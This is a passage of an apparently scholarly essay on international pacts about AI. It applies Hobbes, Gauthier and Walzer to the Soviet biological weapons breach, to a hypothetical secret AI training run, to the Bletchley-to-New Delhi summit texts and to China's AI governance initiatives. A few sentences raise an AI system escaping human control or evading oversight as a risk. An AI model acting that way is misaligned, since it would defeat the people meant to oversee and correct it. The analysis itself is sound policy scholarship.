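The breach would look different if Soviet leaders had believed that the Americans were cheating too, and the United States gave them some grounds to believe it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's renunciation, they used a double agent to claim that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

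Historians have not settled how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen, from 1986 to 1992, never mention the deception. Both judgments could be right. A government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more anthrax because it thought its rival was making some.

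Belief also seems to have varied with rank. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons, but some thought the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known better, but did not necessarily tell their subordinates or civilian decision-makers. Direct evidence did little to reduce suspicion. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

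Money and careers mattered as well. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted funds for genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed, and he won them by promising the generals new weapons. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas lists six likely reasons for the Soviet decision, including the high probability of keeping the programme secret, which is the situation the Foole has in mind.

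### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Hobbes's Foole asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, according to *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool* (Corsa, 2011). He grants that people make covenants, Hobbes's word for promises to perform later, and that breaking one is unjust. But because everyone has to look after himself, the Foole thinks it is reasonable to keep or break a covenant depending on which benefits him.

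Hobbes thinks that if two people exchange promises and neither has any security that the other will perform, there is no covenant to break. Whether one party must keep its promise becomes a question only when the other has already done its share, or when some power will make it do so. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) analyses David Hume's standard example, in which two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. If one helps with his neighbour's harvest today, the question is why the neighbour should help him tomorrow. By 1972 the United States was in the position of the farmer who had helped first, since it had been destroying its biological weapons stocks in front of the press.

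Under Hobbes's rule, fear of American cheating would not have excused the Soviet breach. A party may abandon a covenant if it reasonably suspects that the other will not perform, but the suspicion must come from something that happened after the promise. The Central Committee had made its decision before the promise. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka distinguished defensive violations, which protect a party that expects the other to cheat, from offensive ones, which take advantage of a party that is complying. On the evidence, the Soviet breach was mainly offensive.

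Hobbes replies that the Foole should judge an action by what he could reasonably expect beforehand, so a man who does something likely to destroy him has acted unreasonably even if luck saves him. Hobbes also argues that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. Someone who "declareth" that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join or stay in an alliance only if his allies make a mistake, and he cannot reasonably rely on that to stay alive.

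On one reading, set out in the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433*, Hobbes means that breaking a covenant never has the higher expected value, even though it sometimes turns out well. Kavka objected, in a passage quoted in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson 2015), that expected value favours the breach if the chance of discovery is small enough and the prize large enough. He therefore read Hobbes as a rule egoist, who thinks that people should follow whichever rules serve them best over a lifetime, even when a breach looks profitable. People who allow themselves exceptions for safe and lucrative cases tend to mistake other cases for safe and lucrative ones.

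Kinch Hoekstra takes Hobbes's word "declareth" as a sign that Hobbes is mainly arguing against an explicit Foole, who says openly that he will break his promises when it suits him. Such a man is plainly unwise, because nobody will deal with him. But Peter Hayes replied that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one", and Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly objects that Hobbes treats breaking a rule as the same as announcing the breach. If Hoekstra is right about the text, Hobbes's argument is good but does not apply to the Soviet Union, which never declared that it would break its promises.

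### A breach that stays secret

Vanderschraaf deals with the silent case by imagining an Invisible Foole, whose breaches never harm his reputation. He suggests that even this Foole might hold back, because he might lose his power of concealment, or because his victims, unable to tell who is cheating them, might stop keeping promises to anyone. First an accident and then defectors exposed the Soviet secret, but the treaty's members did not respond by abandoning it. They spent the 1990s trying to add the verification it lacked, until the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001.

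The length of the delay makes a large difference to the Foole's sums. Suppose that each year two states receive 2/3 apiece if both keep a treaty and 1/3 apiece if both break it, and that a state which cheats an honest partner receives 1 and leaves the partner with 0. Once the honest state discovers the breach, it stops complying for good. Let d stand for the weight that a government gives next year's payoff compared with this year's, and let T be the number of years before discovery. Then:

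- keeping the treaty is worth (2/3)/(1 − d);
- breaking it is worth (1 − d^T + d^T/3)/(1 − d), from T years at 1 followed by 1/3 for ever.

Keeping the promise is better for a government only if d^T is greater than 1/2, where d is how much it values next year relative to this year and T is the number of years before cheating is discovered. If discovery takes one year, d needs only to exceed 0.5. If it takes seventeen years, roughly the time from the signing in 1972 to the first defection, d must exceed about 0.96. Leaders who may lose power in five years seldom value the future that much.

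The actual penalty for cheating was also milder than this model assumes. The United States did not start making biological weapons again, and it signed the START Treaty with Gorbachev in July 1991 while he was still denying the programme. Hobbes expected allies to expel a cheat, but Washington needed Gorbachev's help to reduce nuclear weapons, which were more dangerous than anthrax. States often need each other's help even when one of them has cheated.

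Still, the Soviet Union probably gained little. The programme was secret, so it could not deter anyone, and the bombers and sprays it developed could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. It killed at least 66 Soviet citizens, and nobody has shown that it killed any enemy. Hobbes might have called the Soviet leaders foolish for overrating what they stood to gain, but a state is not one person weighing his own good. Ovchinnikov and the generals got their budgets, while the people downwind of the laboratory bore the risk.

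### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that the Foole should ask what sort of agent it is in his interest to be, rather than whether to keep a particular promise. The Foole is a straightforward maximiser, who does whatever benefits him most on each occasion. A constrained maximiser keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when cheating would benefit her more, but she does not cooperate with people she recognises as cheats.

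If everyone could read everyone else's character, constrained people would work together and receive 2/3 each, while cheats, whom nobody would trust, would receive only 1/3. If nobody could read anyone's character, the cheats would do better. Gauthier assumed that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but not with certainty.

He used the same four payoffs as above. Let r be the share of constrained people in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a cheat exploits a constrained person because he recognises her as constrained and she doesn't recognise him as a cheat. In all other encounters both sides refuse to cooperate and receive 1/3.

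A constrained person therefore starts from 1/3. She gains another 1/3 when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a cheat exploits her, so she can expect:

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A cheat also starts from 1/3, and gains 2/3 whenever he exploits a constrained person, so he can expect:

1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to:

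p/q > (r + 1)/r

When half the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 3. Gauthier's own example meets this condition. If constrained people cooperate in two-thirds of their encounters with one another and are exploited in one-fifth of their encounters with cheats, p/q is 10/3. But when only a fifth of the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 6, and the same abilities are no longer enough. The threshold never falls below 2, however many people are constrained.

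The inequality helps to explain what went wrong in 1972. The United States destroyed its stocks in public, so a cheat could easily see that it had disarmed, while the treaty gave Washington almost no way to see what Moscow was doing. Together these made q high. When only one side is open, that side is easier to exploit, which is a problem for a democracy that makes pacts with a secretive government. The FBI and the US Army made matters worse with false reports that lowered p by making an honest state look like a cheat.

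### A secret AI training run

Suppose two governments agree not to train AI systems above a certain size, and one of them considers a secret training run, the long computation that produces a new system, to get ahead. With only two parties, r becomes each government's estimate of the chance that the other is the constrained kind, rather than a share of a population.

Verification would have to raise the ratio p/q, as some invented figures illustrate. Without inspections, two honest governments might trust each other half the time (p = 0.5), and a cheat might get away with a secret training run 40 per cent of the time (q = 0.4). The ratio is then only 1.25, and constraint is irrational however likely each side thinks it is that the other is honest. If inspectors visited data centres and accounted for the chips, p might rise to 0.9 and q fall to 0.1. The ratio would then be 9, and constraint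 would be rational even if each side thought there was only a one-in-five chance that the other was honest.

An inspection system can also fail by raising false alarms about honest governments. If q stays at 0.1 but false alarms lower p to 0.4, the ratio is 4. That is enough for governments that put the chance of the other being honest at one in two, but too little for those that put it at one in five. False alarms are a serious worry for AI because the chips that train a forbidden system can also run permitted ones, much as a vaccine laboratory can work on a weapon.

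Time is a further problem. The Soviet Union kept its secret for years and got little for it, but a training run might finish within months and give its owner a lasting advantage. If inspectors discover the run only afterwards, the cheat already has the system and can copy it, so what matters for q is whether they find it before it ends. (The payoffs also assume that cheating is the cheat's best outcome, which a government that expected to lose control of the system would deny.)

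Sverdlovsk suggests that a government that secretly breaches a treaty also cannot easily warn others about an accident in a programme it says does not exist. If a secret AI system escaped, the officials who knew most about it would have to admit to a treaty violation to ask for help.

### Rational compliance and obligation

Even if the inequality holds, it shows only that an agent benefits from being the sort who keeps agreements. Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) casts doubt on whether this makes keeping any particular agreement rational. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. By the afternoon, anyone who earned the money already has it, and so seems to have no reason to drink. Similarly, a government might benefit from being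 trustworthy until its rival disarms, and then have no further reason to comply.

Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational to adopt, the actions that express it are rational too. The constrained maximiser does not recalculate when her turn comes, and if she did, she would really be a straightforward maximiser. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, since a disposition to act irrationally may sometimes be useful. The argument also fits states less well than people. A new leader can quickly reverse a country's disposition, and Zilinskas repeats a report that Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971, "We communists have to string along with the capitalists for a while."

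A deeper objection is that a self-interested reason to keep a promise is not an obligation at all. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that showing people how they will gain from doing their duty can make them want to do it, but cannot show that they ought to. When someone breaks a promise, the person he made it to has a complaint that does not depend on whether the promise-breaker miscalculated his own interests.

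Gauthier answered that morality consists of impartial constraints on self-interest that rational people would accept. Self-interest explains why the constrained maximiser accepts the constraint, but once she accepts it, she no longer treats her own advantage as a reason to cheat. She also keeps only fair agreements, and Gauthier did not count an agreement as fair if one side had improved its bargaining position by making the other worse off. This brings her close to having a content-independent reason to keep her agreements. She would report an embarrassing accident because she had agreed to report accidents, even if she would rather hide this one.

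But her reason depends on the odds, which is not usually true of promises. If q rises because inspectors lose access, constraint stops being rational and, on Gauthier's account, the obligation ends too. She also owes nothing to those who have nothing to offer her. Gauthier accepted this, but it is a serious limit on a theory meant to support pacts about the survival of humanity.

Under international law, by contrast, a treaty in force binds a state regardless of why it signed or whether compliance still serves its interests. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires parties to perform such a treaty in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda*. The Vienna Convention took effect only in 1980, but article 26 codified a much older custom. The biological weapons treaty therefore bound the Soviet Union from 1975, whatever its leaders intended.

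The law does allow states to protect their survival. A serious breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend or end a treaty. The biological weapons treaty also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". If Soviet leaders had believed that a secret American programme threatened their country, they could have used that clause. They would have had to give their reasons to the other members and the Security Council, and would have lost the advantage of surprise.

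A legal obligation does not explain why states should obey the law. No treaty can explain it either, because a treaty declaring that treaties bind would rely on the rule it was meant to establish. States may support that rule only because they all want to be able to make treaties. If so, the obligation again rests on self-interest, which the Foole uses to justify breaking promises. Yet Gorbachev told Bush and Thatcher that there was no biological weapons programme. He never claimed to them that the treaty had stopped binding his country once it no longer served Soviet interests.

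## The Bletchley Declaration: one norm, several moral readings

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, rival governments first acknowledged together that AI could do catastrophic harm. Unlike the promise the Soviet Union broke, whose meaning was fairly clear, the declaration contains almost nothing that a government could break, and the governments that signed it had different harms in mind.

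### What the signatories agreed to

Britain hosted the meeting at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. The signatories include both the United States and China, as well as Saudi Arabia, Israel, Ukraine and Rwanda, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

The survival norm appears in one sentence about the most capable AI models: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories mention misuse, problems controlling AI, cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. They do not mention extinction or say who might be harmed.

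The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories to very little, and does not require any government to test a model, report an accident or stop a project. The signatories resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, to support a network of scientific research, and to meet again in 2024. Each country will write its own policies, which may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The firmest language concerns the developers of frontier AI, who have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

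The signatories also welcomed efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms". China and Saudi Arabia signed alongside governments that regularly criticise their record on both, which suggests that the signatories did not have to agree on what the words meant. The UK government's press release (2023) nevertheless announced a "shared understanding" of the opportunities and risks.

### Two kinds of universalism

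Michael Walzer's *Nation and Universe* (1989) helps explain how governments can share a phrase and still mean different things by it. Walzer finds two kinds of universalism in the Hebrew Bible. The first, covering-law universalism, holds that there is one God, and therefore one law, one justice and one right way to live. Isaiah imagines the nations all going up the same mountain. In this view, some people already know the law and the rest have to learn it, which is why the view has often suited missionaries and empires.

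Walzer calls the other kind reiterative universalism. It starts from the book of Amos, where God asks the Israelites whether he did not also bring the Philistines out of Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. Every oppressed people can have its own exodus, and each exodus is good, but the Philistines need not end up with Israel's laws. People learn this by meeting others and noticing that those others make much the same claims as they do.

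Walzer compares moral codes to schools designed by a hundred architects from different times and places. No design is so perfect that it makes the others unnecessary. But because the schools are all for human beings, they will share some features, and a critic can fault a school that lacks them.

Walzer accepts that people can compare moral codes and abstract from them something like Hart's minimum content of natural law, but he denies that anyone could write down the one correct version. Every statement of it is also an interpretation, written in a particular language and shaped by a particular philosophy.

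He also suspects that evil varies less than good. Societies have produced many accounts of the good life, but hardly anyone has worked out a theory of the bad one. If he is right, rivals should find it easier to agree on a disaster to avoid than on a future to build, which is encouraging for survival pacts.

This contrast helps sort proposals about AI. Bessent hopes to write American values into the rules and then take those rules to the world, which is a fairly pure case of covering-law thinking. A reiterative universalist would expect China to reach its own rules from its own history, and would look for the overlap afterwards.

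### The signs in Prague

Walzer's later book, *Thick and Thin* (1994), begins with a television clip from late 1989 of people marching through Prague with signs marked "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer knew little about their culture, but he understood the signs at once and felt he could have joined the march.

The marchers wanted newspapers they could believe and leaders who did not lie to them; they were not defending a philosophical theory of truth. By "justice" they meant an end to arbitrary arrests and to the privileges of the party elite. When the same people later had to design a health service, they would argue from their own history and would not expect foreigners to copy the result.

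Walzer thinks morality is thick from the start, and that the thin part shows only on special occasions, such as a crisis or a confrontation with a tyrant. Philosophers usually suppose the reverse, that a thin morality comes first and each society then adapts it to local conditions. On Walzer's view, societies can have similar moral ideas without having developed them from a common thin morality.

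Thin morality can still be strongly felt. Walzer calls the minimum "morality close to the bone", and says that people repeat its demands with passion when someone denies them. He expects a list of these demands to consist mostly of prohibitions, on murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. But he says that people march together for a while and then go back to their own parades, and he denies that the demands add up to a morality that could stand by itself.

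On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration that included a sentence about catastrophic harm from AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies on a plan to test new models for dangers.

The comparison fits badly in other ways. Walzer could understand the marchers because most people remember tyranny or have heard stories about it. Nobody has such memories of an AI catastrophe, so each government has to imagine one based on what it already fears.

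The marchers were also protesting against a communist government, whereas governments themselves issued the Bletchley Declaration. Walzer asks his readers to imagine a similar march in Beijing, where the Chinese army had crushed one five years before he wrote. His minimal morality rules out tyranny. The survival norm does not, so it is thinner than his, and China can join a survival pact partly because the pact doesn't cover such protests.

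### How four governments read the phrase

Six days before the summit, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that terrorists might use it to spread destruction. In the most extreme case, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over this. After the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament about a new institute that would test models and a scientific report that would collect the evidence. On the British reading, the danger comes from criminals or from AI itself, anyone might die, and experts should measure the risk.

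The American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. She accepted that AI might help people make bioweapons or launch huge cyberattacks. But she asked whether it was also "existential" for a pensioner to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because a biased system had misread his face. She suggested that a flood of false information could be existential for democracy. In her examples, harm is partly a matter of rights, and insurers and police forces inflict some of it.

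Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports the delegation's view that AI governance affects "the fate of all of humanity", which is consistent with China's doctrine of a shared future for mankind. The delegation also asked governments to give development and security equal weight, to respect one another as equals, and to give developing countries more of a say. On this reading, a country can suffer from too little AI as well as from dangerous AI. China would presumably put some of the blame for too little AI on the United States, which had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China two weeks before the summit.

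India's view is easiest to see in the declaration of the summit it hosted in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) begins with a Sanskrit principle that the embassy translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The rest is mostly about cheap access to computing, training for workers, and AI that countries can adapt to local needs. On this account, the main danger is that most of humanity will be left out.

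All four governments talk about humanity in general, not only their own citizens, but they disagree about who does the harm and what counts as harm. Harris's speech describes police use of facial recognition as a danger, while in China it is an ordinary tool of public security. A government that fears misuse would see a ban on selling chips as a way to prevent a catastrophe, but one that fears exclusion would see the ban itself as a harm.

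These differences do not divide democracies from autocracies. India is a democracy, but its position on access to AI is closer to China's than to Britain's.

Philosophers call it convergence justification when parties accept the same arrangement for different reasons. The governments at Bletchley had different reasons and also partly different disasters in mind, so a rule that protected people from one disaster might do nothing about another.

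### From Seoul to New Delhi

Governments held three more summits in the series over the next 27 months. At Seoul, the leaders of a smaller group also issued a declaration, but the ministers' statement dealt most directly with severe risks.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | The worst harms in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and Saudi Arabia | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
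| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and Saudi Arabia but not China | Severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the US or Britain | No catastrophe, only praise for the two earlier summits' work on safety |
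| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Iran | None |

The survival language became more specific at Seoul but later disappeared. The ministers described particular abilities that would make a model dangerous and promised to work out thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

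The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the other delegations that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although that text is no clearer about global governance or national security.

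The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi text. Its endorsers come closest to Bletchley when they note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The same paragraph already appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the summit's final day, so nobody cut a warning from it at the last minute. The agreement was nonbinding, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported, and most of its clauses only "take note of" voluntary schemes.

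Seoul and New Delhi fit a pattern in which the texts became vaguer as more countries joined, but Paris does not, because its text was vague and it still lost two of the most important signatories. Changes of government and the host's wishes seem to have mattered at least as much. New members did not simply outvote the old ones. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text, which lacks the kind of warning about catastrophe they had signed at Bletchley.

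Walzer could explain this by saying that a moral minimum comes into view in a crisis and recedes into ordinary politics afterwards. In 2023 ChatGPT was new, and hundreds of researchers and executives had just signed a statement about the risk of extinction. By early 2026 the delegates wanted to talk about investment. The worry about human control returned later that year, in the meetings between Trump and Xi.

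Silence about a norm is also weak evidence that governments have abandoned it, unless one would expect them to mention it. A trade agreement that omits murder does not imply that its parties approve of it, but one would expect a firearms law to mention murder, and an international declaration on AI is more like a firearms law. Walzer says that people insist on minimal demands with passion. These governments let theirs go rather easily, which suggests that for many of them the sentence at Bletchley was more diplomatic wording than moral conviction.

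### Whether a minimum can guide anyone

This would not surprise the critics of thin morality. Several of them contributed to Haddock, Roberts and Sutch's *Principles and Political Order* (2006), a collection of essays on the idea that a few moral principles apply everywhere. Mark Evans accepts that some very thin principles might inform any reasonable practice, but doubts that anyone can resolve a real dilemma with them. Axel Kaehne argues that abstract principles leave too many options open, and that people draw on their own culture to choose among them.

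The Bletchley sentence is open to this criticism. Someone who wants to avoid a catastrophe could equally call for a halt to the most advanced AI or for their own country to build it before a more reckless one does.

Walzer could reply that he never meant the minimum to settle policy. The prophet Isaiah condemned people for "grinding the face of the poor", and readers today can see that this was unjust, even if they disagree about what the poor are owed. An onlooker could also tell which side to take in Prague just by knowing what was wrong.

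This reply works less well for AI, because Isaiah and the marchers were talking about wrongs that were already happening. If governments recognise an AI catastrophe only when they see one, they will be too late to prevent it. They need thresholds and tests, and they have to agree on these while the danger is still disputed.

A moral minimum with enough content to guide anyone may reflect one particular moral tradition. Walzer himself makes this objection to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who looked for the minimum in the rules of fair discussion. Walzer argues that the rules needed to make speakers free and equal already contain much of liberal democracy.

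The summit texts also reflect local traditions. The Bletchley signatories wrote about transparency, accountability and fundamental freedoms, terms familiar in London and Brussels, while the New Delhi text draws on Sanskrit. Even scholars who set out to state a minimal morality tend to work from within a tradition. Ames, Lim and Yang's recent collection *Formulating a Minimalist Morality for a New Planetary Order*, to which Walzer contributed, is subtitled *Alternative Cultural Perspectives*.

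Walzer admits that there is no moral Esperanto, and that even real Esperanto is much closer to European languages than to any others. Americans and Europeans will state the minimum in terms of rights, and he assumes that other people can translate it. A rough translation is enough for an onlooker at a march, but it is more of a problem in an agreement, where two governments may each comply with their own version and accuse the other of cheating.

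### Roberts on society and the person

Peri Roberts, one of the editors of *Principles and Political Order*, asks whether the overlap between thick moralities is "a happy accident" or exists "for good reason". Survival pacts raise much the same question of whether rivals share a value or merely have interests that coincide.

Roberts starts from the idea that people must be able to follow the reasons they are given, so anyone giving a reason must assume something about the listener. Within a family one can usually assume love, but it would be foolish to assume it of strangers. People can revise such assumptions when they meet someone new, so no border permanently prevents them from reasoning with each other. Roberts adds, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that nobody can be sure how far the effects of an action will reach. The audience for reasons on some questions may therefore be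 everyone, and an AI system that could escape human control surely raises such a question.

An argument addressed to everyone has to assume as little as possible. Roberts thinks it needs only "bare concepts" of society and the person, and he finds such concepts in Rawls and O'Neill. For O'Neill, questions of justice arise wherever several agents may affect one another and nothing guarantees harmony between them. Persons are beings who can follow some form of social life and look for some means to their ends, and who depend on one another in varying degrees.

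The United States and China fit this description of a society as easily as two neighbours do. O'Neill's concept of a person also leaves out nationality, so a reason built on it would count American and Chinese deaths equally. A survival pact based on that reason would then rest on a shared value, not just on interests that happen to coincide. But Roberts does not derive any particular rule. He expects plausible bare concepts to be hard to find and thinks people would have to keep revising them.

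In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer had already given a reason to distrust this method. He warned that theorists who start from equal respect for every agent will find no obvious place to stop before they have described a complete just society, leaving the agents nothing to work out for themselves. Rawls's concept of society as a *fair* system of cooperation shows the danger, since two governments that agreed on what was fair would hardly need a thin morality.

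Walzer thinks moralities overlap because people make them in response to experiences that recur everywhere, above all oppression, vulnerability and fear. The overlap therefore comes more from history than from logic.

Bruce Haddock, another of the editors, objects that Walzer only describes how people argue, without showing that any of them are right. The objection is serious because many societies agreed for centuries that slavery was acceptable. Walzer would answer that no morality can serve oppressors alone, since a slave-owner who claims freedom for himself gives his slaves an argument for claiming it too.

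That answer depends on seeing the slave as someone who can make moral claims. Roberts therefore seems to be right at least that Walzer needs a concept of the person as well. Walzer comes close to saying so when he calls people "morally creative human beings" who can recognise one another as such. A government that did not see foreigners this way would have no reason to care about the overlap.

### When one country's choices endanger another

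Anyone who recognises other peoples as moral makers has a reason to care whether they survive. If a disaster killed everyone in China and spared the United States, a whole way of making moral sense of the world would end, along with over a billion lives. An American who accepted Walzer's view would want to prevent this even if he were safe himself. Reiterative universalism thus supports the survival norm as a shared value, at least for those who hold both.

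For Walzer, it is also immoral to deny other people the right to work out their own way of life, a wrong the Bletchley signatories did not mention. A country that used AI to impose its way of life on all the others would commit a very grave wrong, even if nobody died. Beijing and Washington may each fear this from the other at least as much as they fear an accident.

The same respect for other peoples leads Walzer to think that outsiders may not force a nation to change just because they disapprove of its choices. But he makes an exception when those choices threaten the lives or liberties of others. A reckless AI project could threaten people everywhere, so a country running one could not dismiss foreign objections as interference in its own affairs.

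Walzer's exception does not settle who decides that a project is reckless. If each government judges for itself, governments will again disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, and a country could present an attack on a rival's data centres as self-defence. A common body might judge more fairly. Sutch (2009), in *International justice and the reform of global governance*, shows that Walzer came to favour a mixture of national, regional and global institutions, with weaker state sovereignty than his early work defended. But a shared fear of catastrophe would not give a common body the right to be obeyed. The Bletchley signatories left each country to classify the risks according to its own circumstances, and did not try to create a common judge.

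## China's AI governance initiatives: a shared future as a universal value

When the Chinese delegation at Bletchley said that AI governance affects the fate of all humanity, it repeated a line from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced two weeks earlier. The Initiative also says that AI should help to build a "community with a shared future for mankind", the central phrase of Xi's foreign policy. Chinese officials present this as a universal value, but critics think the phrase means a world in which governments don't interfere in one another's affairs. If the officials mean it, one of the two leading AI powers already treats humanity's survival as a shared value, and a survival pact with China could rest on that value as well as on fear.

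### How the phrase reached the UN

The Chinese expression is *renlei mingyun gongtongti*. *Mingyun* means fate, and official translators at first rendered the phrase as "community of common destiny". President Hu Jintao spoke of such a community in 2007, but he meant only mainland China and Taiwan. In his report to the 2012 Communist Party congress, he extended the idea to all humanity and said that a country pursuing its own interests should accommodate the legitimate concerns of others.

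Xi took up the phrase in Moscow in 2013 and devoted a speech to it at the UN in Geneva in January 2017. Two months later the Security Council included it in a resolution on Afghanistan, with the United States, Britain and France voting in favour. In March 2018 China's legislature added it to the preamble of the constitution. The same sentence of the preamble names the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China has professed since the 1950s and which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference.

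By then Western governments had become suspicious. Later that month, in the UN Human Rights Council, the United States cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution that used the phrase. Its delegate complained that the friendly language would help autocratic states at the expense of people's rights. In 2020 six countries, including Britain, the United States and India, objected to a line about a common future in a draft UN declaration because it sounded too much like Beijing's phrase, and the drafters changed it.

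The Initiative's other appearances at the UN prove very little. China sent it to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, but *Contribution by China* (2025) carries a disclaimer that the views are the contributor's own.

### What the AI texts ask for

China followed the Initiative with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A shorter declaration came between them, and the 2026 conference produced two more plans, on development and on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The Initiative and the Action Plan cover most of what matters for a survival pact:

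- Catastrophic risk: The Initiative warns of risks that are hard to foresee, and of terrorists and criminals misusing AI. The Action Plan calls for risk assessments, shared information about threats and emergency responses. Neither mentions human extinction.
- Human control: Under the Initiative, developers should make sure that AI always remains under human control, and major powers should be prudent with military AI. The Action Plan makes "safe and controllable" AI one of its principles.
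- Sovereignty: Anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws.
- Development: All countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. Most of the Action Plan's thirteen points concern matters such as infrastructure, data, industry and help for poorer countries.
- Non-interference: The Initiative opposes using superior AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs, "social systems and social order".

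Chinese officials are franker about catastrophe at home. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical framework that warned of AI trying to seize control from humans, and the 2025 revision mentioned a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. The diplomatic texts are probably milder because they address poorer countries that are more worried about missing out on AI. In its *World AI Conference Recap*, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found the Action Plan's safety proposals detailed but was unsure how anyone would carry them out.

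### Which clauses need the doctrine

Almost any government could accept the clauses on human control, testing and terrorism. Non-interference also has support outside China, since the UN Charter contains a version of it. In November 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said he would tell Xi that China should not interfere in Canada's affairs. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China upholds that principle (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 11, 2026*, 2026). Both governments endorsed the norm but disagreed about whether China was following it.

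India objected in 2020 to wording that echoed China's shared-future phrase, but it belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose leaders endorsed AI cooperation based on "respecting national sovereignty", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

Other clauses are more closely tied to Beijing's politics. The Initiative's opposition to exclusive groups and technological monopolies, for example, brings to mind American limits on chip sales. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, also says that AI should conform to the "common values of all humanity", which it lists as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Few people would reject that list, but the party speaks of common values partly to avoid the term "universal values", which a 2013 internal directive treated as a Western idea to resist.

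In November 2026, a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether meetings between the presidents of China, Russia and the United States might weaken institutions in which other countries have a voice. The ministry's spokesperson answered that all countries are equal and that China wants "greater democracy in international relations", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026). This may mean democracy between governments, which a one-party state can support without holding competitive elections at home.

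The term for safety is similarly ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The Initiative gives development and *anquan* equal weight, which could mean that AI must not escape human control, or that it must not endanger the state. Xi's national security doctrine puts political security first, including the Communist Party's leadership. A text about AI safety can therefore cover regime survival without mentioning it. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) interpreted Xi's speech at the 2026 conference as putting stability ahead of near-term gains, but did not specify whose stability.

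### The World AI Cooperation Organization

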